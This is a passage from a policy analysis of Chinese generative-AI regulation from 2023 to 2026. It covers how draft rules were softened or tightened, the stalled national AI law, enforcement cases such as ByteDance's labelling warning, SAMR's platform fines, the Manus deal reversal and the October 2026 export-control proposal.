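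The changes between the draft and the Interim Measures also helped many smaller companies, so if Baidu did lobby for them, it helped its competitors too. Under the draft, a small company building on someone else's open-source model would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen and retrain a model it might not know how to retrain. Baidu could at least have tried to meet these requirements. Zhang likewise thinks the narrower security assessment helped start-ups with few lawyers.

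Abiri and Huang (2023) did not see the final rules as soft. In *A Red Flag?*, they argue that Beijing had decided to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. But the CAC's list had 1,245 services by October 2026, so the rules are unlikely to have slowed the industry much.

### The AI companion rules of 2026

The CAC's next big consultation was about chatbots that act as friends or lovers. It published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) lists five agencies behind the final text of 10 April, including the NDRC and MIIT. The rules took effect on 15 July.

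Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the CAC's draft rules on AI companions excluded companies' internal use from the start. The CAC had learned from 2023, and this time nobody had to ask for that exemption. The draft still caused a heated debate among Chinese AI specialists.

aisafetychina (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, compares the two versions. The newsletter belongs to Concordia AI, a safety organisation that has itself joined a TC260 working group. It finds that the final rules are generally easier for companies to follow:

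- They apply only to services offering "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants.
- When a user seems suicidal, the draft required a human to take over the conversation. The final text requires "necessary intervention measures", including assistance, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.
- The chapter on regulating services is now about promoting them as well, and the list of encouraged uses includes childcare.

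Protections for minors became stricter after the draft. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. They must provide different modes for different age groups, whereas the draft required a single mode for minors. They must also keep minors away from content that might lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.

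The narrower scope looks at least partly like better drafting. The draft, as worded in a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, already covered only services that interacted with people emotionally, but almost any polite chatbot does that a little. Han Kun's lawyers wrote in January that the phrase might need clarifying. The final text adds the word "continuous", which also appears in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. But in a Chinese journal article on the final rules, the legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) complain that the definitions need more work and that it isn't clear enough which companies the rules cover.

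The change to the suicide provision is harder to defend as a drafting fix. Suppose a service has ten million daily users and one in 10,000 of them shows signs of a crisis. The company would need trained people to step into 1,000 conversations a day, and more if its software raised false alarms. That is expensive but possible, unlike guaranteeing that all training data is true. aisafetychina says it had expected the CAC to remove duties that industry would struggle to meet at scale, but a company that simply didn't want to pay could also say a duty was difficult at scale. The companies saved money, and an adult in danger may now get an automatic message and a call to a relative instead of the human intervention the draft required. There are reasonable arguments for the change, since an untrained employee could make things worse.

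Companies lost a whole group of customers to the ban on virtual partners for minors, and they got no exception. No source names a company that lobbied on the ban or on staffing costs. If any did, they did better on staffing costs than on the ban, where an official who gave in would have taken a much greater political risk. An official who let a company skip a test for dangerous capabilities would face no comparable risk until something went wrong.

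Rules can also get tougher between draft and final version even when the ministry in charge is meant to promote the industry. In spring 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies finalised their rules on ethics reviews for AI projects. The draft had told institutions to set up ethics committees "where conditions permit", and the final version removed that escape clause. It also barred review centres from doing both the initial and the expert review of the same project. Companies can lower the cost of complying by handing their reviews to outside centres.

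### The missing AI law

The most important rule that firms may have influenced is an AI law that China has not yet passed. The State Council put a draft of the law on its annual legislative plan on 31 May 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), but more than three years later there is still no official draft. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) describes narrower laws, regulations and mandatory standards in its place. A developer that ignored a severe risk would face a warning, a small fine or a suspension, unless an existing statute covered that risk.

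Three groups of scholars have written the law that the government hasn't.

| Lead institution | Date | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 2023 | About 30 pages; not limited to services for the public |
| China University of Political Science and Law | March 2024 | About 30 pages; special supervision of "critical AI" |
| Nanjing University | April 2026 | 13 pages of principles, leaving the details to later rules |

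The first draft would have mattered most to frontier developers. Sun and Zeng noticed that, unlike the Interim Measures, it was not limited to services offered to the public, so it could have covered models that a company uses only internally.

The second draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and others, is friendlier to industry in one respect, since it would let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. In a 2023 article welcoming the Interim Measures, Zhang Linghan had written that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity, which Singer and Sheehan describe as a common saying in party circles. A scholar who believes this will propose lenient rules even if no company asks for them.

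The Nanjing draft bans some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and defines a high-risk category that includes systems whose capabilities could cause systemic risk. Its lead author, Chen Kun, sees it as the first of four laws, with a separate statute on risk to follow. A short basic law could be a useful start, but, without serious penalties of its own, it would leave ministries as limited as they are now.

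Official opinion currently favours small rules over a systematic law, which is an obstacle for all three drafts. In April 2026, while many legal writers were calling for an AI law, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Beijing sometimes uses state media to signal its intentions, but two articles don't amount to a decision.

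One explanation for the delay is that Beijing didn't want to burden its companies. Singer and Sheehan describe the delay as part of the turn towards growth after ChatGPT. During that period, the NDRC also promoted checks on how new regulations would affect the economy and business sentiment. Such checks require officials to consider companies' interests even if no company contacts them.

The other explanation is that Chinese regulators prefer to learn from small rules before they write big ones. Their treatment of fake videos is an example. In 2019, two months after the face-swapping app Zao caused a public outcry, regulators issued a hasty rule with vague labelling requirements. The deep synthesis rules of 2022 required watermarks, a technical standard followed in 2023, and in 2025 the CAC issued measures on labelling alone. Singer and Sheehan say the CAC also learned from the early rules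 what information was useful and what companies could technically do.

The preference for small rules is older than the rapprochement. The CAC wrote its first two AI regulations during the crackdown on technology companies, so the companies probably didn't create that preference, though the turn to growth probably helps explain why the law stalled when it did. The CAC may also prefer small rules because it writes most of them, whereas it would have to share control of a national law with the legislature and the State Council.

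If regulators are learning step by step, they should eventually write rules for severe risks, as they did for labels. The safety rules that Beijing announced in November 2026 are a better test of that than the missing law.

### Telling lobbying from better drafting

Lobbying and advice on better drafting often look the same, because the companies are the ones who know whether a requirement can work. A developer that tells the CAC it can't verify all its training data is protecting its profits and telling the truth. In 2023 many independent scholars could confirm that the developer was right. Far fewer people outside the companies could check a claim that a test for biological misuse would take six months, so even officials who wanted to be strict might relax the rule.

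The best evidence of the companies' influence would be a full list of their requests, including those the CAC turned down. Public statements show some of the requests that were granted, but a company that wins two requests out of 20 has much less power than one that wins two out of three. Drafts from before and after the ministries' last review would show whether the NDRC or the public comments had softened the text. Interviews with drafters could also help, as they did in the case of the delivery workers.

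Even without such documents, what replaced a weakened duty can suggest why it was weakened. The CAC replaced the impossible accuracy guarantee with a duty of effort, and TC260 then added a test that models can fail, which looks more like fixing a badly drafted rule than giving in to lobbying. Lobbying would be the better guess if officials had dropped the guarantee and put nothing in its place. Another clue is whether a duty returns once companies can meet it. Companion services will get better at recognising users in crisis, which should reduce false alarms and make human help cheaper. If the CAC still doesn't require human help then, the limits of the technology will no longer justify leaving it out.

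Firms have a more open route into technical standards, which they sometimes help write. Sun and Zeng report that more than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and NetEase, drafted the industry standards for generative AI that an MIIT research institute introduced in 2023. Many practical details of Chinese AI rules end up in standards, so a company that lost the argument over a regulation could still help decide how hard it is to comply.

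## Who is punished, for what, and how hard?

China's most prominent penalty against an AI developer so far is a warning. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content properly: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character chatbot app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Local CAC offices summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem and issued warnings, according to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. The CAC announced no fine. The authorities did punish the staff responsible, but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details.

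The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, but regulators at first focused on writing rules and running the filing system. Legal 500 describes a recent shift towards active supervision, and the main published cases date from 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Target | Regulator | Breach | Legal basis | Published penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 35 apps, including the chatbots Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi | National Cybersecurity Information Center | Collecting personal data without authorisation or need | Personal information rules | Public naming |
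| November 2025 | A batch of mobile apps | CAC | Missing visible or hidden AI labels | Labelling Measures | Summons, correction orders, removal from app stores |
| February 2026 | Seven platform operators, including Alibaba and Tencent | Market regulator (SAMR) | None announced; reminder about promotions, possibly for AI apps | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Summons |
| 2026 | Businesses trading on the names of DeepSeek and ChatGPT | Market regulator (SAMR) | Misleading customers | Unfair competition rules | Published finding of a violation |
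| April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | CAC | Ineffective AI labels | Cybersecurity Law, Interim Measures, Labelling Measures | Summons, correction orders, warnings, unspecified penalties for staff |
| April to July 2026 | More than 14,000 AI products | CAC | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | Several CAC rules | "Dealt with" |
| August 2026 | People in 14 rumour cases, several involving AI | Police | Fake videos of car crashes, among other things | Public order and criminal law | Mostly administrative penalties, one criminal charge |
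| November 2026 | An internet user surnamed Ma | Police | Fake video of a glass bridge collapsing | Criminal law | Criminal compulsory measures, such as detention or bail |

### The labelling duty

ByteDance's breach was easy to find. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (the Labelling Measures) took effect in September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard. They require both explicit and implicit labels, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains. People can see the explicit label, while the implicit one is stored in the file's metadata, which most viewers never open.

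If someone asks Jimeng AI for a picture of a flooded street in Shanghai, both the picture and the exported file must carry a visible mark that identifies the image as AI-generated. The file must also contain hidden data that names the provider and gives the content a number. If the user posts the picture on Douyin, Douyin must check for the hidden label, put a clear notice next to the post, and give users a way to declare that they used AI. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* lists failures on all these points among the breaches that the CAC found in November 2025, less than three months after the duty began.

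An inspector can check most of this on a phone in ten minutes by making a picture, looking for the mark, exporting the file and reading its metadata. The inspector doesn't need the company's cooperation or special access to the model, and a second inspector should get the same result. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would take specialists and much closer access.

A company can also add labels without retraining its model or delaying a launch, so enforcing the labeling duty barely hurts Beijing in its competition with American developers. The warning to ByteDance is therefore weak evidence of whether the CAC would hold up a ByteDance model over a problem that was harder to fix.

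The duty has a weakness, since a screenshot usually leaves out the hidden label and a user can crop out the visible one. Perhaps for this reason, the largest numbers of penalties fall on people who post content. In February 2026 regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items (TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). By May the authorities had removed over 98,000 accounts for publishing unlabelled AI content (OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026). In July the CAC confirmed that short-video platforms had taken further action under a labelling policy it had issued in May (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed short video platforms took measures*, 2026).

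### The campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns called *Qinglang*, or "clear and bright". In each one, local offices and platforms spend a few months looking for problems on a set list and report how many they have dealt with. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) describes one against AI misuse that began on 30 April 2025. The campaign's first phase covered illegal AI applications and labels, and the second covered rumours, pornography and other harmful content. A larger campaign followed in April 2026.

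| Action | Items removed | Accounts dealt with | AI products dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 |
| Shanghai's part, by 12 June 2025 | over 820,000 | over 1,400 | about 2,700 AI agents |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 |
| 2026 campaign, September count | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 websites and apps |

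The 2025 totals come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the Shanghai figures come from TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the two sets are comparable, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the items removed nationwide. Shanghai surely didn't produce that share of the country's illegal AI content, but its regulator had directed several big platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove material. The totals therefore depend heavily on which local office pushes which platforms.

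The September 2026 figures in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) probably cover only the second phase, because the first phase alone removed more items than the reported total. The second phase dealt with far fewer products than the first but nearly twice as many accounts, which fits its targets, mostly false, violent or vulgar content and the impersonation of real people.

The first phase in 2026 matters more for AI developers. According to the CAC's statement in 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the phase's four main targets were services that had not filed or registered their models, weak safety review and filtering, missing labels, and poisoned training data, meaning material planted in a training set to change a model's answers. The campaign also removed more than 1,300 AI goods from sale and took down nine open-source datasets.

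The CAC doesn't say how many of the 14,000 products were unfiled services or what happened to each one. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) translates the outcome as removal, but the Chinese word, *chuzhi*, is broader and could cover an app that added a missing label and stayed online.

Large companies help enforce the filing rules against unfiled services. In the same statement, the CAC reported that Huawei's app store now specifically checks the filing and labelling of generative AI apps. A small developer may therefore learn from Huawei, rather than from a regulator, that it has broken the filing rules. App stores run by Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have also tightened their vetting and recheck apps they had already accepted.

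Other agencies run their own campaigns. The broadcasting regulator targeted AI-altered versions of classic television dramas and stories about revolutionary heroes. Platforms had removed nearly 29,000 such videos by the end of March 2026, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). In June the CAC penalised accounts that had used AI to fabricate military news, which it said damaged the armed forces' image (Jiang, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, 2026).

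### From a summons to a criminal case

A summons is the mildest official response to a breach. A correction order adds a deadline for fixing the breach, and a formal warning or public criticism puts it on record. Fines and confiscation of illegal income are more severe. Regulators can also suspend a service or have app stores remove it, and police can open a criminal case for serious offences.

Officials don't have to impose these sanctions one at a time, from mildest to harshest. ByteDance got a summons, correction orders and warnings together, and the CAC announced summonses and removals for the November 2025 apps in a single notice. In June 2025 the CAC was still planning to "standardize sanction protocols", according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Until then, at least, companies in different provinces could probably expect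 different treatment for the same violation.

The criminal cases in the table all concern people who used AI rather than companies that built it. One user, Ma, posted a fake video of people fleeing as a glass bridge broke apart at Zhangjiajie, a tourist site in Hunan. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that police took criminal measures against him because the video caused public panic.

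The fine a company risks depends on which law regulators use. In October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017. The new version, which took effect in January 2026, raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.49 million), according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The table applies each maximum to a company with domestic sales of about 456 billion yuan, a figure derived from Alibaba's 2021 fine of 18.228 billion yuan, which was 4% of its sales.

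| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with sales of 456 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Monopoly Law | 10% of annual sales | 45.6 billion yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 5% of annual revenue | 22.8 billion yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, as revised | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Interim Measures, where no statute applies | None | None |

ByteDance's published fines for its labelling failure came to 0% of its revenue, while Alibaba's fine during the crackdown came to 4%. Even the largest fine under the Cybersecurity Law would have been 0.002% of sales for a company of Alibaba's size, but it would be 4% for a start-up with sales of 250 million yuan. A fixed maximum is therefore much harder on small companies than on champions, even if officials treat everyone alike.

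The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules against ByteDance, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The Cybersecurity Law carries fines, so the CAC either chose not to fine the company or didn't announce a fine.

The law's new article on AI places no duty on developers, so it gives the CAC little more to enforce. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, points out that the article is in a chapter on how the state will promote cybersecurity and doesn't directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks. The larger fines therefore apply only to breaches of the law's other articles.

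Courts can also hold AI companies liable. In a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. Another court decided that a platform could be liable for defamation when its AI search function made up information (Legal 500 describes both cases). Such lawsuits usually need a plaintiff who has already been harmed, so they are a poor way to make developers test for disasters that haven't happened.

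### The market regulator returns

Regulators have gone back to fining large platforms in public, though not over AI. After the crackdown, they had mostly dealt with companies quietly. By June 2026 they were announcing investigations and naming offenders again, with at least four announcements on one Thursday (Chen 2026, *‘Not a crackdown’*).

The market regulator, SAMR, began modestly. In December 2025 it ordered Kuaishou Shop, the e-commerce arm of the short-video company Kuaishou, to pay 26.7 million yuan for failures including unreasonable merchant fees and poor consumer protection. In January 2026 it opened an antitrust investigation into Trip.com, the country's largest online travel company. In February it summoned seven platform operators and told them to follow the law in their promotions. CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) suggests this may have been about the cash gifts ("red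 envelopes") they were using to promote AI before the Chinese New Year.

The first very large fines concerned cakes. On 17 April SAMR penalised seven platforms a total of 3.6 billion yuan for letting "ghost" food vendors use fake or borrowed licences. The vendors took orders and passed them to whichever kitchen bid lowest. One customer paid 252 yuan for a cake that a supplier had agreed to make for 80. Zhang Yushuo (2026), in *‘Ghost Shops’ Land Pinduoduo, Other Chinese E-Commerce Giants With Over USD500 Million*, breaks down the total:

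- Pinduoduo: 1.5 billion yuan
- Meituan: 746 million yuan
- JD.com: 635 million yuan
- Taobao Flash Buy, Alibaba's delivery service: 558 million yuan
- Douyin, Taobao and Tmall: about 140 million yuan together

SAMR had found more than 3.6 million illegal orders, so the penalty works out at about 1,000 yuan per order. SAMR also fined the platforms' legal representatives and food safety directors 19.7 million yuan. Under the food safety and e-commerce laws, it stopped the platforms from adding new cake and dessert sellers for three to nine months (Cheng (2026), in *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan*). Pinduoduo staff shut a door on an investigating official and broke his finger.

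In July SAMR fined Trip.com 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated another 1.658 billion in illegal gains, more in total than all seven food platforms paid together. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) reports that the company had used its control over search traffic to push hotels into signing exclusive deals and offering the lowest prices online. Trip.com also had to refund 122 million yuan to hotels.

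The fine alone came to 7.5% of Trip.com's domestic sales in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*). That is nearly twice Alibaba's rate in 2021 and more than twice Meituan's, so the regulator went higher up the legal range than it had in those crackdown cases. The rapprochement hasn't put big platforms beyond the reach of competition law. Investors had been worried since the start of the year, and between then and the day before the decision, Trip.com's shares lost more than 40% of their peak value.

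Officials present all this as routine, using the word *changtaihua*, which English-language state media translate as "regular" or "normalized". Global Times' *China's top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026) cites a People's Daily report that called the Trip.com case a landmark of normalised antitrust regulation. Zhu Tian, an economist at a Shanghai business school, said flatly, "It's not a crackdown", and added that memories of 2021 had never faded.

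The official description is fairly convincing. In November 2025, SAMR published draft antitrust guidelines that warned platforms about exclusive deals and demands for the lowest price. It then investigated Trip.com for six months and stated which law it applied, what conduct it was punishing and how it calculated the penalty. Ant Group got much less explanation when the stock exchange halted its listing in 2020.

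Penalties under regular supervision may still increase. At a press conference in September 2026, Zhu Jianqiao, head of SAMR's online trading department, said the regulator wanted to add proportional fines and business suspensions to the E-commerce Law, according to China National Radio (2026). SAMR's spokesperson, Shu Wei, also promised tighter antitrust enforcement and action against destructive price wars, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). No official has announced a similar revision for AI breaches, but if one gave the CAC proportional fines, champions would have much more to lose.

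### Do champions get gentler treatment?

The CAC describes champions more favorably than other companies. In its July 2026 statement on the 14,000 products, it named no offenders but praised Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek for their safeguards. In September it reported that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of their chatbots' training data and answers.

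That doesn't prove favouritism, because the offences differ. Some of the small apps in Shanghai's 2025 campaign existed to undress people in photographs or clone their voices without permission, and no correction order would make such an app acceptable. ByteDance's video editor is a legitimate product missing a label, and a sensible regulator would tell the company to add it.

A fair comparison needs companies of different sizes that committed the same breach. The labelling cases of November 2025 come closest, since some apps were removed from app stores while the CAC reported no such penalty for ByteDance. But Bird & Bird list the penalties for the whole batch together, so readers cannot tell which companies' apps were removed or whether their breaches were worse than ByteDance's.

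Champions haven't escaped public embarrassment. In May 2025, three months after Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, a national cybersecurity centre named Zhipu's chatbot, Qingyan, and Moonshot's Kimi among 35 apps that had collected personal data illegally, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The personal information law allows heavy fines, but the only published consequence was the naming.

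The best evidence about champions comes from April 2026, when regulators penalised ByteDance twice in 11 days. SAMR fined Douyin over its cake sellers on 17 April, and the CAC warned the three AI products on 28 April. Douyin, Taobao and Tmall together paid about 14 times the maximum fine under the revised Cybersecurity Law. Beijing is evidently willing to fine ByteDance and Alibaba, so the light penalties under the AI rules seem to reflect the rules themselves rather than leniency towards the companies.

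Two explanations fit this pattern. Beijing may want to spare AI in particular, as Angela Zhang's account of strategic leniency would suggest. Or SAMR may have better laws to work with, since it could set the food fines by the number of vendors each platform had failed to check. If the second explanation is right, a strong AI safety statute would change how champions are treated even if Beijing's attitude to them stayed the same.

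Regulators can also be lenient when a company corrects a violation quickly, which helps large companies. Under platform pricing rules from December 2025, they may waive the penalty for a minor violation that the company quickly corrects and that does no harm. Any company can use such a clause, but ByteDance has lawyers and engineers who can fix a fault within days. If the CAC takes the same approach to AI, a small start-up is more likely than ByteDance to miss the deadline for correction.

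Some enforcement protects companies directly. SAMR has acted against businesses that pretended to be connected with DeepSeek or sold a "ChatGPT Chinese Version". In August 2026 police publicised 14 cases in a drive to protect businesses from online rumours. According to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), one man used AI to fake a car crash, and another invented a story that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. Carmakers deserve protection from fake crashes, but people who see real accidents may now hesitate to post about them, and Chinese regulators need to hear about those accidents.

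### No published penalty for a severe risk

None of the published penalties concerned a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or the loss of human control over AI. When the CAC launched the 2026 campaign, it said it would examine large models' safety review mechanisms (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). In the July results, this had come to mean whether platforms could review and filter content well enough.

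Two of the CAC's examples of good practice concerned AI safety more directly. It praised MiniMax for detecting and blocking people who used AI to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek for screening its training data for malicious samples that could secretly manipulate a model. The CAC evidently knows about these dangers, but so far it has praised companies that address them and has not publicly punished any that don't.

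The CAC could probably punish a provider in narrow circumstances. The Interim Measures require a provider to act when users break the law with its service, so a company that knew customers were writing malware and did nothing would be in breach. The CAC would have a much weaker case against a company that never tested whether its model could write malware.

No binding rule requires such a test, so the lack of penalties is poor evidence of Beijing's will. During the 2026 campaign, Zhejiang's CAC office did go beyond checking labels to at least some technical supervision of how models behave. As part of work on content review, training data and data poisoning, it had companies improve their models' judgement of meaning and run frequent repeat tests.

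### What regulators leave out

Chinese regulators choose which cases the public sees. Zhu Jianqiao's plans for online trading included investigating "a batch" of illegal cases and exposing "a batch" of typical ones. These "typical" cases are meant to teach other companies a lesson, and officials have no reason to pick representative ones. Regulators also choose when to release the details. SAMR penalised Kuaishou Shop in December and released the details on 30 January.

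Officials may have settled a case at a private summons or published it only on a county government's website. They would also have good reason to keep quiet about a severe risk, because a public notice that a popular model can help design a pathogen would show criminals which model to download.

The omissions probably make small offenders look more numerous and champions look more compliant than they are. But secrecy could also hide strict treatment of champions, such as the CAC delaying one of their models.

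SAMR has promised more openness, but only on antitrust. People's Daily reports that the regulator will investigate every antitrust case in areas such as the platform economy and publish the results promptly. The CAC has made no such promise for AI, and it has not yet said what happened to the ByteDance employees it punished in April.

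## When does Beijing make its champions pay?

In April 2026 the CAC gave ByteDance only a warning over missing AI labels. Seven months earlier the same agency had reportedly told ByteDance to stop buying a chip it wanted for its data centres. Since 2025 Beijing has made at least three large demands of AI companies outside its AI safety rules, each for national security or self-reliance.

| | Nvidia chips | Manus | Export controls |
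|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | 27 April 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| Order | Stop buying certain chips | Undo the company's sale to Meta | Register exports of 23 AI technologies, with bans and licences to follow |
| Agency | CAC | NDRC | Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Legal form | Unpublished instruction | One-sentence decision under investment security rules | Public announcement under the Foreign Trade Law |
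| Cost to firms | Weaker chips and higher power use, partly refunded | Meta lost the company, and Manus lost its biggest partner | So far, a form |
| Compliance | Purchases apparently stopped, but old chips stayed in use | Complete after three and a half months | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days |

### Nvidia chips

In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security holes in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export controls. Nvidia denied that the holes existed. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened chip. No agency is known to have published the instruction, so a company that wanted to challenge it would have had no document to take to court.

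Local governments already cover part of the companies' extra costs with cheap electricity, and Beijing may now also grant them an exception. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), citing The Information, reported in September that Beijing was considering letting the two companies buy a new Nvidia chip built for high-end professional computers. MIIT had approached them and other large firms about it.

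The report describes this as resuming purchases, so the companies had evidently obeyed, at least for some chips. Some data centres kept using Nvidia chips they already owned and did without the electricity discount.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which Beijing imposed a burden on companies it favours. ByteDance and Alibaba were competing with American developers who could buy the best chips, and Beijing denied them some of the weaker chips that Washington still let them buy. But the burden is hard to measure, because American controls already kept the best chips out of legal trade. If Beijing grants the exception, its preference for self-reliance over better models will have lasted about a year in this form.

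### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. When it appeared in March 2025, state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). That summer the company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. In December Meta bought the company for about $2 billion.

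The commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*, but a different agency made the decision. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the full decision in one sentence: the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to revoke it. The notice gave no reasons, and OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that it did not name Meta.

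Beijing had other tools, but they were slower or weaker. O'Melveny explains that technology export controls and data transfer rules couldn't have undone a change of ownership. Merger control might have, but the market regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and had to publish its reasoning. The investment security rules, in force since 2021, gave the NDRC much more discretion, though nobody had used them to unwind a completed deal before.

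Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* raised two doubts about whether the order would work. The rules cover investment inside China, but Meta had bought a Singapore company. If the parties refused to comply, China could order them to dispose of the shares, but neither Meta nor Manus was in China, where it could be forced to do so.

Neither doubt mattered in the end. From early June Meta kept Manus's staff out of its internal data systems and began phasing out its use of Manus's services, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026). *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported on 12 June that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. Singapore did not object. Its minister for national development said that Singapore doesn't decide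 whether a technology company may leave its home country, though the deal had broken no Singaporean law.

In August, Tencent and other original shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus told users it would delete some data created since Meta took over, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports.

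It is less clear who bore the losses. The investors planned to buy Manus back for the $2 billion Meta had spent, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *Manus 16个月* (2026), a commentary in Huxiu, argues that Meta also kept what it had learned from running an AI agent on its own platforms, which the order could not reverse. The founder, Xiao Hong, lost a planned job as a Meta vice-president. Manus's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million to $400–500 million, but Huxiu warned that most of it could disappear once the company left Meta.

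Investors still backed Manus. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and others, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). If that includes the new money, the company was worth about $3.5 billion without it, 75% more than the planned buyback price. Tencent and the other buyers may have made a large gain as a result of the national security order.

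Manus is therefore weak evidence that Beijing imposes losses on its champions, because the company had already left China and the party that lost it was American. The case is stronger evidence of Beijing's reach and determination. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that the order came days before a possible visit by Donald Trump, while Beijing and Washington were negotiating over mutual investment.

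Beijing also accepted a risk to its own industry. Trivium warned that founders might avoid starting companies in China if they couldn't leave later. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the ruling would have a chilling effect on Chinese AI. DeepSeek's huge second funding round six months later shows that at least domestic investment continued. It would be much harder to count the founders who quietly register their next company in Singapore.

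### The export controls of October 2026

After blocking the Manus deal, Beijing began writing general rules. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies and 17 technologies in biomedicine and solar power to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They took comments until 15 November.

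Alongside the proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires companies, with immediate effect, to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way, until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and also when a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of technology in China. The last requirement would cover a sale like Manus's if the technology were still in China.

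The catalogue would treat the technologies differently depending on what they do, what data they use and how they leave the country:

- **Banned:** AI that generates and mutates malicious code, large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.
- **Allowed with a licence:** AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, models trained on data the state classes as "important", and agents above a certain level of performance.
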